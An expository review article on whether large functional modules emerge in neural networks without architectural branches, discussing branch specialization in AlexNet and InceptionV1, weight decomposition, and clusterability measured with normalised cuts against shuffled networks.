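# Emergent modularity in neural networks: do large functional units form without architectural branches?

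## What would count as a functional unit larger than a circuit?

Emergent modularity is the division of a neural network into large parts with different functions, without its designer having built those parts in. The idea comes from the study of the brain, where one patch of cortex responds mainly to faces and a set of other patches handles language. AI researchers want to know whether training alone produces anything comparable. The answer affects how well we can understand networks with billions of connections. In a comparison of methods from neuroscience and AI research, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that where functions separate cleanly, an investigator can study each part by itself.

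### Neurons, features and circuits

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activity. A weight is the strength of a single connection. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same input and send their activities to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

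A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies each of its small grids of weights at every position in an image. Each grid produces a map of activities called a channel, which researchers usually count as one neuron. In a recurrent network, the activities at one moment feed back into the same neurons at the next, so the network can carry information through a task that unfolds over time. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate layers that move information between tokens (words or fragments of words) with feed-forward networks. Each feed-forward network expands a token's representation into a large hidden layer, whose units are the feed-forward neurons, and then shrinks it again.

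The terms for small structures come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). A feature is a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of neurons that tracks something in the input. In the simplest case it is one neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. They traced how the network builds these neurons from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers, and how later neurons use them to detect circles and three-dimensional shapes. Some neurons respond to several different things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

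Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, asked what might exist between the scale of a circuit and that of a layer. The circuits they studied often have fewer than a dozen features, while the layer that holds the curve detectors has 480 channels. They compared the circuits already described to small veins, and nobody knew whether a neural network had anything like a heart or a respiratory system.

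### Boundaries that the builder drew

The easiest large parts to find are those that engineers built in. Voss and colleagues define a branch as a sequence of layers that, for a time, receives no information from the computations running parallel to it. Their earliest example is the image network AlexNet. Its first two layers are split into two halves that exchange no information until after the second layer, because its builders had to spread the training over two graphics processors.

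InceptionV1 has nine blocks of four branches each. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the first block, which sends the same input down all four branches. Three branches end in grids of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 weights, and the fourth begins by pooling neighbouring values. The branches produce 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, which the block joins into one 256-channel output. Szegedy and colleagues wanted a deeper and wider network within a fixed computing budget, and they say they chose the grid sizes more for convenience than necessity. AlexNet's halves and some of Inception's branches still came to hold different kinds of features, although nobody had assigned features to them.

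The language-model version is the mixture-of-experts layer, in which several smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, stand in parallel where an ordinary transformer has one. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, the few with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that the experts in two open models were more coherent than chance but far from having one topic each, such as medicine or mathematics. For each expert, the study took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single topic would have all 20 in one cluster, and a random draw would spread them over about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B.

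That result is evidence against experts specialising by topic, but they could specialise in other ways. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also examines OLMoE-1B-7B. From the tokens each expert's output favours, it concludes that experts in the deep layers specialise in narrow operations, such as grammatical ones. Whether an expert looks specialised can therefore depend on how its job is described. A sharp boundary in the architecture is not enough to determine whether the part inside it has a single job, or what kind of job to look for.

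The definition of a branch is also imprecise. Many networks, including transformers, add each layer's output to a running sum, and Voss and colleagues note that one can redraw such layers as parallel branches. In practice, a network "without branches" is one whose design does not divide the neurons within a layer into separate groups.

### Three meanings of "module"

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compares modularity to beauty in art because everyone agrees that it matters but nobody can say exactly what it is. This is partly because the word has three meanings. A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. A functional module is a group of neurons or weights needed for one kind of task but not for others. In anatomy, a module is often also a patch of tissue with a border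 around it.

A toy network shows how the meanings differ. It has two layers of four neurons each, a1 to a4 and b1 to b4, and the table gives the absolute value of each weight between the layers.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Neurons a1, a2, b1 and b2 form one group, and the other four form a second. The eight weights within the groups sum to 7.2 and the eight between them sum to 0.8, so a tenth of the total weight is between the groups. The groups are structural modules by any reasonable standard.

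The table doesn't show whether the groups are functional modules. Suppose all four neurons of the first layer receive the same mixture of colour and shape information, and the network's answer about colour depends on b1 and b3, while its answer about shape depends on b2 and b4. Switching off either group then damages both answers, so the groups are not functional modules even though the wiring is modular.

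If all sixteen absolute weights are instead 0.5, the table no longer favours any grouping. b1 and b2 can still compute something different from b3 and b4, because the signs of their weights can differ. If the answer about colour depends only on b1 and b2, and the answer about shape only on b3 and b4, then switching off b1 and b2 ruins the answer about colour and leaves the answer about shape intact. b1 and b2 then form a functional module, although they are not connected to each other.

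Whether a group's neurons are located together is also a separate question. In an ordinary network, a neuron's number is only its row in a table. If someone swaps a2 with a3 and b2 with b3, along with all their weights, the network gives exactly the same outputs, but the two groups are now interleaved in the table. Neurons have locations only if the network's designer assigns them, as some researchers do.

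Experiments would have to show how often real networks resemble these contrived cases. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) describes the relation between structural and functional modules as unclear. It suggests they may not match, because distinct functions often have to share information and a strict division of the wiring could hinder them.

The brain offers examples of the same mismatch. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose account of mental modules shaped the debate, argued for functional modules, and *From Action to Cognition* points out that he did not require a module to sit in one circumscribed area. Conversely, one area can contain more than one functional unit. In Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that scientists have linked with speech since 1861, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) found two sets of subregions by scanning people one at a time. They report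 in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* that one set responds quite specifically to language, while the surrounding set takes part in a wide range of cognitive tasks.

### How neuroscientists recognise a region

A region, or area, is a stretch of cortex that differs from its neighbours in what it does and how it is built. *Myelin and Modeling* estimates that every normal human brain has perhaps 200 distinguishable areas, on a scale of a few millimetres. A functional network is a set of regions, often far apart, that work together on one kind of task, such as the language network. Neither term has a strict definition. *Retinotopic organization of extrastriate cortex in the owl monkey* calls a visual area "a human label" and lists the evidence that everyone accepts as useful: maps of the visual field, the look of the tissue, its connections,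 its responses and the effects of damage. Proposed criteria work well for the primary visual cortex but have exceptions from the next area onward. There is also no threshold at which specialisation becomes modularity. He et al. say only that a system with very pronounced specialisation might count as modular.

An artificial network has no tissue to stain, but four of the neuroscientists' tests carry over to it in some form.

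1. Selective response. The investigator compares activity during one kind of task with activity during another, for example while a person looks at faces and then at objects, and marks the parts that respond more to the first. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, owes its name to this comparison. The test shows a correlation only. He and colleagues give the case of prefrontal areas that are active when people deceive, where researchers still dispute whether the activity causes anything.

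2. Double dissociation. Damage to part A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. The classic pair is Broca's area, where damage impairs the production of speech, and Wernicke's area, where damage impairs its comprehension. Half of the pattern is weak evidence, because task 1 may simply be harder, so that any damage at all would harm it first. The full pattern excludes that explanation. In an artificial network the damage is an ablation: the experimenter switches off chosen neurons or replaces their activity. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* records an old objection, that the inference from such a pattern to separate parts already presupposes a modular system.

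3. Consistency across individuals. The same region should turn up in other brains. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* reports regions for faces, scenes, words, language and several other functions in virtually every neurotypical person. Their exact positions vary, so researchers first have to find each region in each person by its responses, which takes 14 minutes in the scanner. The counterpart of a second person is a second network, trained from different random starting weights. Neuron 17 in one has nothing to do with neuron 17 in the other, so there too the investigator has to match parts by what they do.

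4. Contiguity in space. A region should be one patch. This test can overturn a settled view: *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants* found two separate face-selective patches, where many had assumed one, in 95.44% of the hemispheres of 1,053 people. Neighbours can also differ sharply. In *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially*, three adjoining regions responded to three different things: thinking about past or future episodes, holding letters in memory, and processing sentences.

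Contiguity is the hardest test to apply to artificial networks, since most of them have no spatial layout. Patterns of connections can be used instead. Each cortical area has its own pattern of connections to the rest of the brain, and *Connectivity Fingerprints* describes how an abrupt change in that pattern marks the border between two areas. In the toy network, a1 and a2 share one pattern of connections and a3 and a4 share another, and the abrupt change between the two pairs marks a border that doesn't depend on how the neurons are numbered.

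In the first two tests, it is also hard to know what to record from or switch off. Suppose two neurons have activities x and y, and one task uses their sum while another uses their difference. Each neuron responds during both tasks, and switching off either one spoils both. But if the experimenter subtracts the average of x and y from each neuron, the sum becomes zero and the difference is unchanged, so only one task suffers. The two functions are separate, but each depends on a combination of the neurons' activities rather than on a single neuron. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have often mistaken this situation for a lack of modules because they used the selectivity of single neurons as a stand-in for double dissociation. The paper reports double dissociations of this kind in recurrent networks where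 ablating individual neurons had revealed none. However, an investigator who looks for such combinations must specify the two functions beforehand, and the result is no longer a group of neurons that can be located in the wiring.

### The question and the answers given to it

If a network's design sets no boundaries within its layers, does a network trained to recognise images, perform several tasks or produce language contain parts much larger than a circuit that pass tests of this kind? If so, what caused those parts to form?

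Voss and colleagues argue that ordinary training divides a network into functional parts even without branches, and that adding a branch only makes this division visible.

Another answer is that networks divide into modules under particular pressures. He and colleagues cite the claim that evolution favours modular brains because they use energy efficiently, and they describe attempts to encourage modules in artificial networks by adding training constraints. On this account, a network divides when connections, distance or activity are penalised, or when its tasks favour separation, and is otherwise unlikely to divide.

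Saha and colleagues reject what they describe as a widespread view, that ordinary networks are too entangled to be called modular. On this view, neurons take part in many functions at once, so any boundary drawn between groups of them cuts across most of what they do.

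## Do branches create specialised parts or only make them visible?

The branches of AlexNet and InceptionV1 may have caused the neurons in them to specialise, by preventing some neurons from using what others compute. Voss and colleagues argue that the branches only exposed a division that would have formed anyway. Their evidence comes largely from inspecting the image patterns that excite each neuron, and they published it in April 2021 in the online journal Distill, as part of a series for early, exploratory work.

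### AlexNet's two halves

In AlexNet's first layer, one half came to hold mostly black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. The other half came to hold mostly low-frequency colour detectors, which respond to broad patches rather than fine detail. AlexNet's builders saw this split in every training run, although which half held which type could vary between runs.

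Voss and colleagues report that the split returns when AlexNet is trained again and appears in other architectures whose first few layers have two branches. It also occurs when the training data is Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Neither the random starting weights nor the ImageNet categories can therefore explain the split. But every network in this comparison had branches, so these results don't show what happens without them.

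The division is much less clear deeper in AlexNet. Voss and colleagues saw something like dozens of small clusters of neurons, each assigned to one half, rather than one overall division, and they found it hard to be confident that they weren't seeing patterns in noise. Their clear examples from later layers come from networks in which one branch is a small fraction of its layer.

### The counts in InceptionV1

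The only counts come from InceptionV1. In its first block, mixed3a, all 9 neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in the branch with 5×5 grids, which has 32 of the block's 256 neurons. In the next block, mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of 480.

If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the first of the 9 detectors would land in the small branch with probability 32/256, the second with probability 31/255, and so on:

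(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

This probability is about 1 in 400 million. The same calculation for the curves multiplies the fractions from 96/480 down to 67/451 and gives about 1.7 × 10⁻²³. Voss and colleagues report the two probabilities more loosely, as less than 1 in 10⁸ and less than 1 in 10²⁰.

These probabilities assume that the categories were fixed before anyone looked at the branches, but the researchers had sorted the neurons into families by hand, and the article presents the families that turned out to be concentrated. "Curve-related" is also a loose category that includes double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain the counts. Even if the researchers had considered a million combinations of category and branch, they should have expected only 0.0025 chance results as extreme as the colour result, and far fewer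 as extreme as the curve result.

The assumption that each neuron is a separate draw is harder to defend. Detectors for curves at different angles have similar functions and can use the same inputs, so they may well form together. If the 30 curve-related neurons counted as only five independent placements, the probability would be about 1 in 3,000. This tendency of related neurons to form together is what the article calls specialisation. The calculation is good evidence against random placement, but it doesn't show what causes the grouping.

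The counts are also better evidence of where a feature is found than of what a branch does. All the curve-related neurons are in one branch, but they make up less than a third of it, and the same branch has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors. A third example, the 5×5 branch of the block mixed4a, appears to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but Voss and colleagues give no count because they had no full classification of that block's neurons.

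In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) studied the same layers with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned set. She found additional curve detectors, each spread over several neurons, for some angles that no single neuron covered. "All 30" is therefore a count of neurons, and the layer has more curve features than that. It is still unclear whether the extra features are also confined to one branch, because in mixed3b Gorton analysed only the 5×5 branch. She assumed that a feature probably sits in the branch whose grid size suits it best.

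Her assumption points to a confound that Voss and colleagues acknowledge. The 5×5 branches are the smallest, but they have the largest grids. A larger grid covers more of the image, which may make it better at detecting curves. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If grid size were the whole explanation, they argue, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should also contain curve detectors and that of mixed3b should also contain colour detectors, but neither does.

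This is a reasonable reply to the claim that grid size explains everything, but grid size and what the following layer requires could still together determine where a feature forms. Retraining the network with equal grids in all four branches would test this directly, and the article reports no such experiment. AlexNet is the cleaner case because its two halves have grids of the same size.

### Why related features might gather in one branch

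Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. Suppose the first layer of one branch happens to start with slightly more colour detectors than the first layer of the neighbouring branch. The second layer of that branch can then build colour features more easily than other features. Because the second layer now uses the colour detectors, training favours still more of them in the first layer. The small initial difference grows until the branch handles mainly colour. Voss and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't test it.

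The loop needs at least two successive layers inside a branch. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, found specialisation with less than that. They studied networks whose output is the sum of several identical branches, f = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M, which differ only in their random starting weights. Training changes a weight in branch k in proportion to a product of two factors:

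(effect of the weight on v_k) × (error of the whole sum f)

All branches share the second factor. Once the sum is right for an example, that factor is zero, and the example no longer changes any branch. If one branch happens to reduce the error on an example early, the others are no longer pushed to learn it. This does not require any exchange between earlier and later layers.

In Brokman and Gilboa's simplest experiments, each branch was a single neuron with one weight and one bias, and the training set had four examples. Typically one neuron handled a given example while the others gave almost no output. When they added more branches, the number of active ones stayed nearly constant. A sum of single neurons is an ordinary hidden layer, so at this scale a branched network is no different from an unbranched one. The result shows a division of labour among neurons rather than the formation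 of a large part.

The same study trained 16 small image networks as parallel branches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some branches became important for particular classes, and others contributed almost nothing. For horses, deer and birds, one branch was most confident about close-ups of heads and another about whole bodies. Probably no one would have predicted this division. The mathematical explanation is less secure than the observation because it depends on assumptions about the trained network that Brokman and Gilboa call sensible but do not prove.

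In the workshop paper *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, Li and Deza (2021) tested branches by ablation, which Voss and colleagues had not done. They trained small networks to predict two numbers about each 32×32-pixel image of a Gabor pattern. After training, they set the output of one branch to zero and measured the resulting error.

Their first network had one convolutional branch and one fully connected branch, in which every neuron receives input from the whole image. The network had to estimate the pattern's angle and the image's average colour. Convolution is well suited to detecting oriented edges, and full connection to averaging over the whole image. In all ten training runs, the angle task ended up in the convolutional branch and the colour task in the fully connected branch, even though the latter had only about a third as many weights. The allocation stayed the same when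 Li and Deza changed the relative importance of the tasks in training.

The second network had two identical convolutional branches, and its tasks were angle and size. The branches still specialised, but less completely. Li and Deza also trained this design on one task at a time, switching after a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training images), and added a method that protects weights important to the earlier task. The table shows the average squared error on the angle task.

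| Network and training | Both branches | Better branch alone | Other branch alone | Neither branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike branches, tasks together | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Identical branches, tasks together | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.272 | 0.338 |
| Identical branches, switching every epoch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Identical branches, switching every 10 epochs | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.340 |

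In the first and third rows, the second branch does not help with angle, since its error is the same as with no branch. In the last row, both branches contribute. Li and Deza conclude that longer blocks of one task spread the work more evenly between the branches. But the intact network in that row is about twelve times worse at the task, so the sharing may partly reflect poor learning. The identical-branch results come from only five training runs each, and the figures in the second row varied widely between runs.

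These experiments address the filter-size confound by showing that identical branches can specialise, so specialisation doesn't require unequal grids. They also show that when branches differ, the difference can determine which branch handles which task, so the unequal grids in InceptionV1 may well have influenced where curve and colour detectors formed. Li and Deza trained no unbranched network for comparison, so their study can't show whether a branch follows a division that would have formed anyway. One of their results suggests that a branch need not follow such a division. When they trained the network with unlike branches on a single task, it used only one branch, although there was no second task to separate from the first. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* found, in another toy set-up, that separate wiring doesn't guarantee specialisation.

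### Residual blocks as branches

Residual networks are the designs with a running sum that Voss and colleagues redraw as parallel branches. If the input is x and the first two blocks of layers compute f₁ and f₂, the sum after both blocks is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

Each block adds one term to the sum. Voss and colleagues say that in very deep networks, such as the 152-layer ResNet-152, such blocks typically specialise. They suspect that a block's exact position matters little in these networks, which would make the blocks behave more like parallel parts.

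The analogy is loose, and the article itself draws it only "to some extent". f₂ receives the output of f₁ as part of its input, whereas a branch has no access to what its neighbours compute. The article also gives no counts for residual networks.

### The test on layers without branches

The central argument starts from the observation that the same divisions recur. Branched and unbranched networks both form Gabor filters and colour detectors in the first layer, so Voss and colleagues presume that the weights connecting those features to the next layer are also similar in both. If so, an unbranched network might contain two sets of neurons with relatively small weights between them, and in a branched network each set would form in its own branch.

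To test this, they made a table of the absolute weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. Using absolute values means that only the size of each weight counts. They then applied a singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table as a sum of simpler tables. In each simpler table, a cell's value is the product of a score for its row, a score for its column and an overall strength. The row scores form the left singular vector, the column scores form the right singular vector, and the strength is the singular value. The first simpler table is the best approximation of this kind to the original, and the second is the best approximation to what remains after subtracting the first.

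The eight-neuron toy network, with weights of 0.9 inside its two groups and 0.1 between them, shows how this can reveal groups.

1. In the first simple table, all eight neurons have a score of 0.5 and the singular value is 2.0. Every cell is 2.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the average weight.
2. In the second, the neurons of one group (a1, a2, b1 and b2) score 0.5, the others score −0.5, and the singular value is 1.6. A cell inside a group is 1.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4, and a cell between the groups is −0.4.
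3. The two tables add up to 0.9 inside the groups and 0.1 between them, which reproduces the original exactly.

The second vector thus separates the groups and the first doesn't. If all the weights were 0.5, the second singular value would be zero.

The method's first vector for InceptionV1 separated colour detectors from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to correspond to frequency. A copy of the network trained on Places gave a similar result. Voss and colleagues conclude that branches only make an existing structure explicit.

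The article says that the first vector separates colour from black and white, which is puzzling. When a table has no negative numbers, the scores in its first vector all have the same sign, apart from zeros and exact ties, because making a negative score positive can only improve the approximation. The first vector therefore can't put two groups on opposite sides of zero, and in the toy network it doesn't distinguish the two groups at all.

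One possible explanation is that the researchers first subtracted an average from the weights, which would remove the toy network's first table and leave the group vector in first place. The article mentions no such step when it describes decomposing the absolute weights, but it refers to the experiments as "weight PCA" in its list of contributions, and principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting averages. The other possibility is that colour and black-and-white neurons have scores of the same sign but different sizes.

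Neurons can have weights of different sizes but still divide them among other neurons in the same proportions. Suppose a1 and a2 each have weights of 0.8 to b1 and b2 and 0.4 to b3 and b4, while a3 and a4 have weights of 0.4 and 0.2 to the same neurons. All four send two-thirds of their total weight to b1 and b2, but the first vector gives a1 and a2 twice the score of a3 and a4 because their weights are larger. Subtracting each column's average doesn't fix this, since a1 and a2 then get positive scores and a3 and a4 negative ones. Dividing each row by its total does, because it makes all four rows identical. Without such a check, a separation by colour could mean that colour detectors connect to different neurons, or only that their weights differ in size.

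Even if the connections do differ, the claim of two sets with little weight between them requires a gap between the sets. A singular vector orders neurons along a line, and it would do so even if their connections changed gradually from one end to the other. The article reports neither the singular values nor the share of weight that crosses between the proposed sets. It also doesn't compare the result with shuffled weights, as researchers who cluster the weights of whole networks do. Chance is unlikely to explain why the vector lines up with colour, but this comparison would show whether the division is any stronger than in random weights.

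The test is also narrow, covering one pair of layers close to the input in two copies of one image network. That network has nine branched blocks further up, which may affect what the early layers learn. The test also didn't include ablations. Switching off the colour neurons and measuring the effect on images that require colour would show whether the proposed set has its own function. Cutting the weights between the two sets, and comparing the damage with that from an equally large random cut, would show whether the network can do without those connections.

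The best support for the article's view is a successful prediction. Because the second vector seemed to follow frequency, Voss and colleagues expected that a layer with more than two branches would divide by frequency as well as colour. They trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch held high-frequency black-and-white filters, another mid-frequency and mostly black-and-white filters, a third mid-frequency colour detectors, and the fourth low-frequency colour detectors. The analysis of unbranched layers had correctly suggested in advance how branched ones would divide. However, this was only one network, and AlexNet's branches already differed partly by frequency, since its colour half consisted of low-frequency detectors.

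The early layers of an image network probably do connect colour and black-and-white detectors somewhat differently, but the evidence doesn't establish that these detectors form two nearly separate parts. The training experiments with identical branches also show that a branched design can concentrate work by itself. A branch may well turn a weak preference into a sharp boundary, partly revealing the division and partly creating it.

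Distill published a comment by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, alongside the article. They were struck that branches specialise without rules specific to each branch, because many neuroscientists would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental mechanisms. They compare branches with the brain's two visual pathways, one for identifying objects and one for locating them, which contain similar neurons but do different work. Nolan and Hawes accept that specialisation seems to emerge even without predetermined branches. But they conclude that the mechanisms that separate such pathways during development may be "absolutely critical", which gives separation a larger role than Voss and colleagues do.

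## Do the weights of trained networks fall into clusters?

Voss and colleagues didn't report how much weight crossed between their proposed groups of neurons, or how much would cross if the weights were random. Filan, Casper and colleagues measured both for whole networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). A network is more clusterable when its neurons can be divided into groups with less connection weight between them. Many of the image networks they trained were more clusterable than chance would explain, but usually only slightly, and some kinds of network didn't exceed chance.

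In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) grouped the neurons within each layer that had similar connections to the layers before and after. They did this because most methods for finding communities assume that members connect mainly to each other, and neurons in the same layer don't connect to each other at all. When they trained one network on three unrelated artificial problems at once, the method recovered three separate parts.

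On artificial data of this kind, networks with clearer groups usually made smaller errors on new examples. On statistics about Japanese municipalities, the correlation between the two was practically zero (−0.028). A follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), identified which inputs and outputs each group served. Filan and colleagues point out that this earlier work didn't show that trained networks are more modular than untrained ones, or than networks with the same weights in a different order.

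### From weights to a score

Filan and colleagues represent a network as a graph, which is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. Each neuron is a point, including the input pixels and the outputs. Edges connect neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's value is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons. In a convolutional network, the points are channels, and the value of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the grid of weights that links them.

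They score a division into k groups with the normalised cut, or n-cut. The formula uses two quantities for each group X. W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges leaving the group. The volume, vol(X), is the sum of the edge weights at every neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end.

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂, rest)/vol(X₂) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k)

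In the eight-neuron toy network, the weights at each neuron add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.0. The group of a1, a2, b1 and b2 therefore has a volume of 8.0, and edges with a total weight of 0.8 leave it. Each group contributes 0.8/8.0 = 0.1, so the n-cut is 0.2. If all sixteen weights are 0.5, the volumes are still 8.0, but edges with a total weight of 4.0 leave each group, so the n-cut is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. No other division of this equal-weight network into two groups has a lower n-cut.

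The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of groups, k. Suppose we pick a group at random, then pick one edge end in that group with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The chance that this edge leads out of the group is W(X, rest)/vol(X). The n-cut is the sum of these chances over all groups, so n-cut/k is their average. This is roughly the share of weight that crosses group boundaries, or exactly that share if all groups have the same volume. The toy network's share is 10%, and it would be 50% if all its weights were equal.

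The share of weight that crosses group boundaries naturally rises with the number of groups. If all weights are equal and each of ten groups contains a tenth of every layer, 90% of the weight crosses a boundary.

### How the algorithm finds the groups

A network with hundreds of neurons can be divided into clusters in far too many ways to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not necessarily the best one.

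1. The algorithm looks for ways of giving each neuron a score so that neurons with strong connections have similar scores. It subtracts from each neuron's score the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. If the result is the same multiple of the original score for every neuron, the set of scores is an eigenvector, and the multiple is its eigenvalue. The table of numbers that performs the subtraction is the normalised graph Laplacian.
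2. It keeps the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, in which neighbours differ least. Each neuron now has k scores, which serve as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
3. A standard method called k-means divides the neurons into k groups. It assigns each neuron to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average position of its neurons, and repeats.

In the toy network, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same score and has an eigenvalue of 0. The second gives neurons in one group a score of 1 and those in the other −1. For a1, the neighbours' weighted average is (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1)/2.0 = 0.8. This is 0.2 less than a1's own score of 1, so the eigenvalue is 0.2. K-means separates the two groups using these scores.

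The next eigenvalue is 1.0, and such a jump suggests the number of groups. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses the largest jump to choose the number of modules. Filan and colleagues instead use 12 modules in most of their experiments.

### Comparing trained networks with their shuffles

A low n-cut doesn't by itself show that training organised the weights. If a few weights are large and most are close to zero, even a random arrangement will have places where a cut crosses little weight. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with 50 shuffled copies. They make each copy by randomly rearranging the weights within each layer, then cluster it and compute its n-cut. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the trained network, so only their arrangement can explain a difference in n-cut.

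Their main experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They trained the networks on either MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, which contains similar images of clothing. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, they trained for another 20 while pruning, gradually setting weights to zero until 90% were gone. They chose pruning because pressure to use fewer connections may cause modularity in biology.

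Some networks also trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Others had a penalty on large weights, either L1, which grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values, or L2, which grows with the sum of their squares. The table gives the MNIST results, averaged over five training runs. Before training, such networks have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

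| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, no addition | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Unpruned, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Unpruned, L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| Unpruned, L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Pruned, no addition | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruned, L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
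| Pruned, L2 penalty | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Without a penalty, every network was more clusterable than all of its shuffles, and the same was true on Fashion-MNIST. Pruning lowered the n-cut of these networks by more than 1, but lowered that of their shuffles by almost as much, so most of the drop came from having fewer weights. Dropout made the gap between the trained network and its shuffles two to three times as large.

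### A reliable difference, but a small one

Filan and colleagues repeated the test on pruned networks, using ten clusters, ten training runs per condition and 320 shuffles per network. Dividing each n-cut by ten gives the approximate share of weight that runs between clusters.

| Data and training | Trained networks | Shuffles | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
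| MNIST, dropout | 67% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 73% | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 65% | 73% | 10 of 10 |

In the first row, the gap is about seven times the standard deviation of the shuffles, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the gap is less than three percentage points, and even with dropout, roughly two-thirds of the weight at a typical group's neurons leads out of the group, so these are weak structural modules at best. Despite its title, an earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

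The difference between reliability and size is even clearer in large networks. Filan and colleagues compared each of six publicly available models trained on ImageNet with 100 shuffles, again using 12 clusters. The shares below are their n-cuts divided by 12.

| Model | Trained network | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
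| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Five of the models had a lower n-cut than all 100 shuffles, and Inception-V3's was lower than 99 of them. For ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, the gap is only about half a percentage point, but this equals dozens of standard deviations because the shuffles' n-cuts hardly vary.

Inception-V3 has the smallest share of weight crossing boundaries between groups, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Shuffling its weights barely changes that share, because the same layers stay connected. Nearly all of its clusterability therefore comes from the design and the sizes of the weights, rather than from how training arranged them. The two VGG models are a better test of whether groups form without branches, because they have none. The gaps between the trained VGG models and their shuffled versions are about three points.

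### What makes the clusters appear

The clusters seem to depend on the network learning something, even if only arbitrary labels. To test whether changing the weights many times is enough to make them more clusterable, Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks couldn't learn. After pruning, the n-cuts were almost the same as those of the shuffles (9.34 and 9.33 without dropout). With only 3,000 images, the networks without dropout memorised all the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles (an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15).

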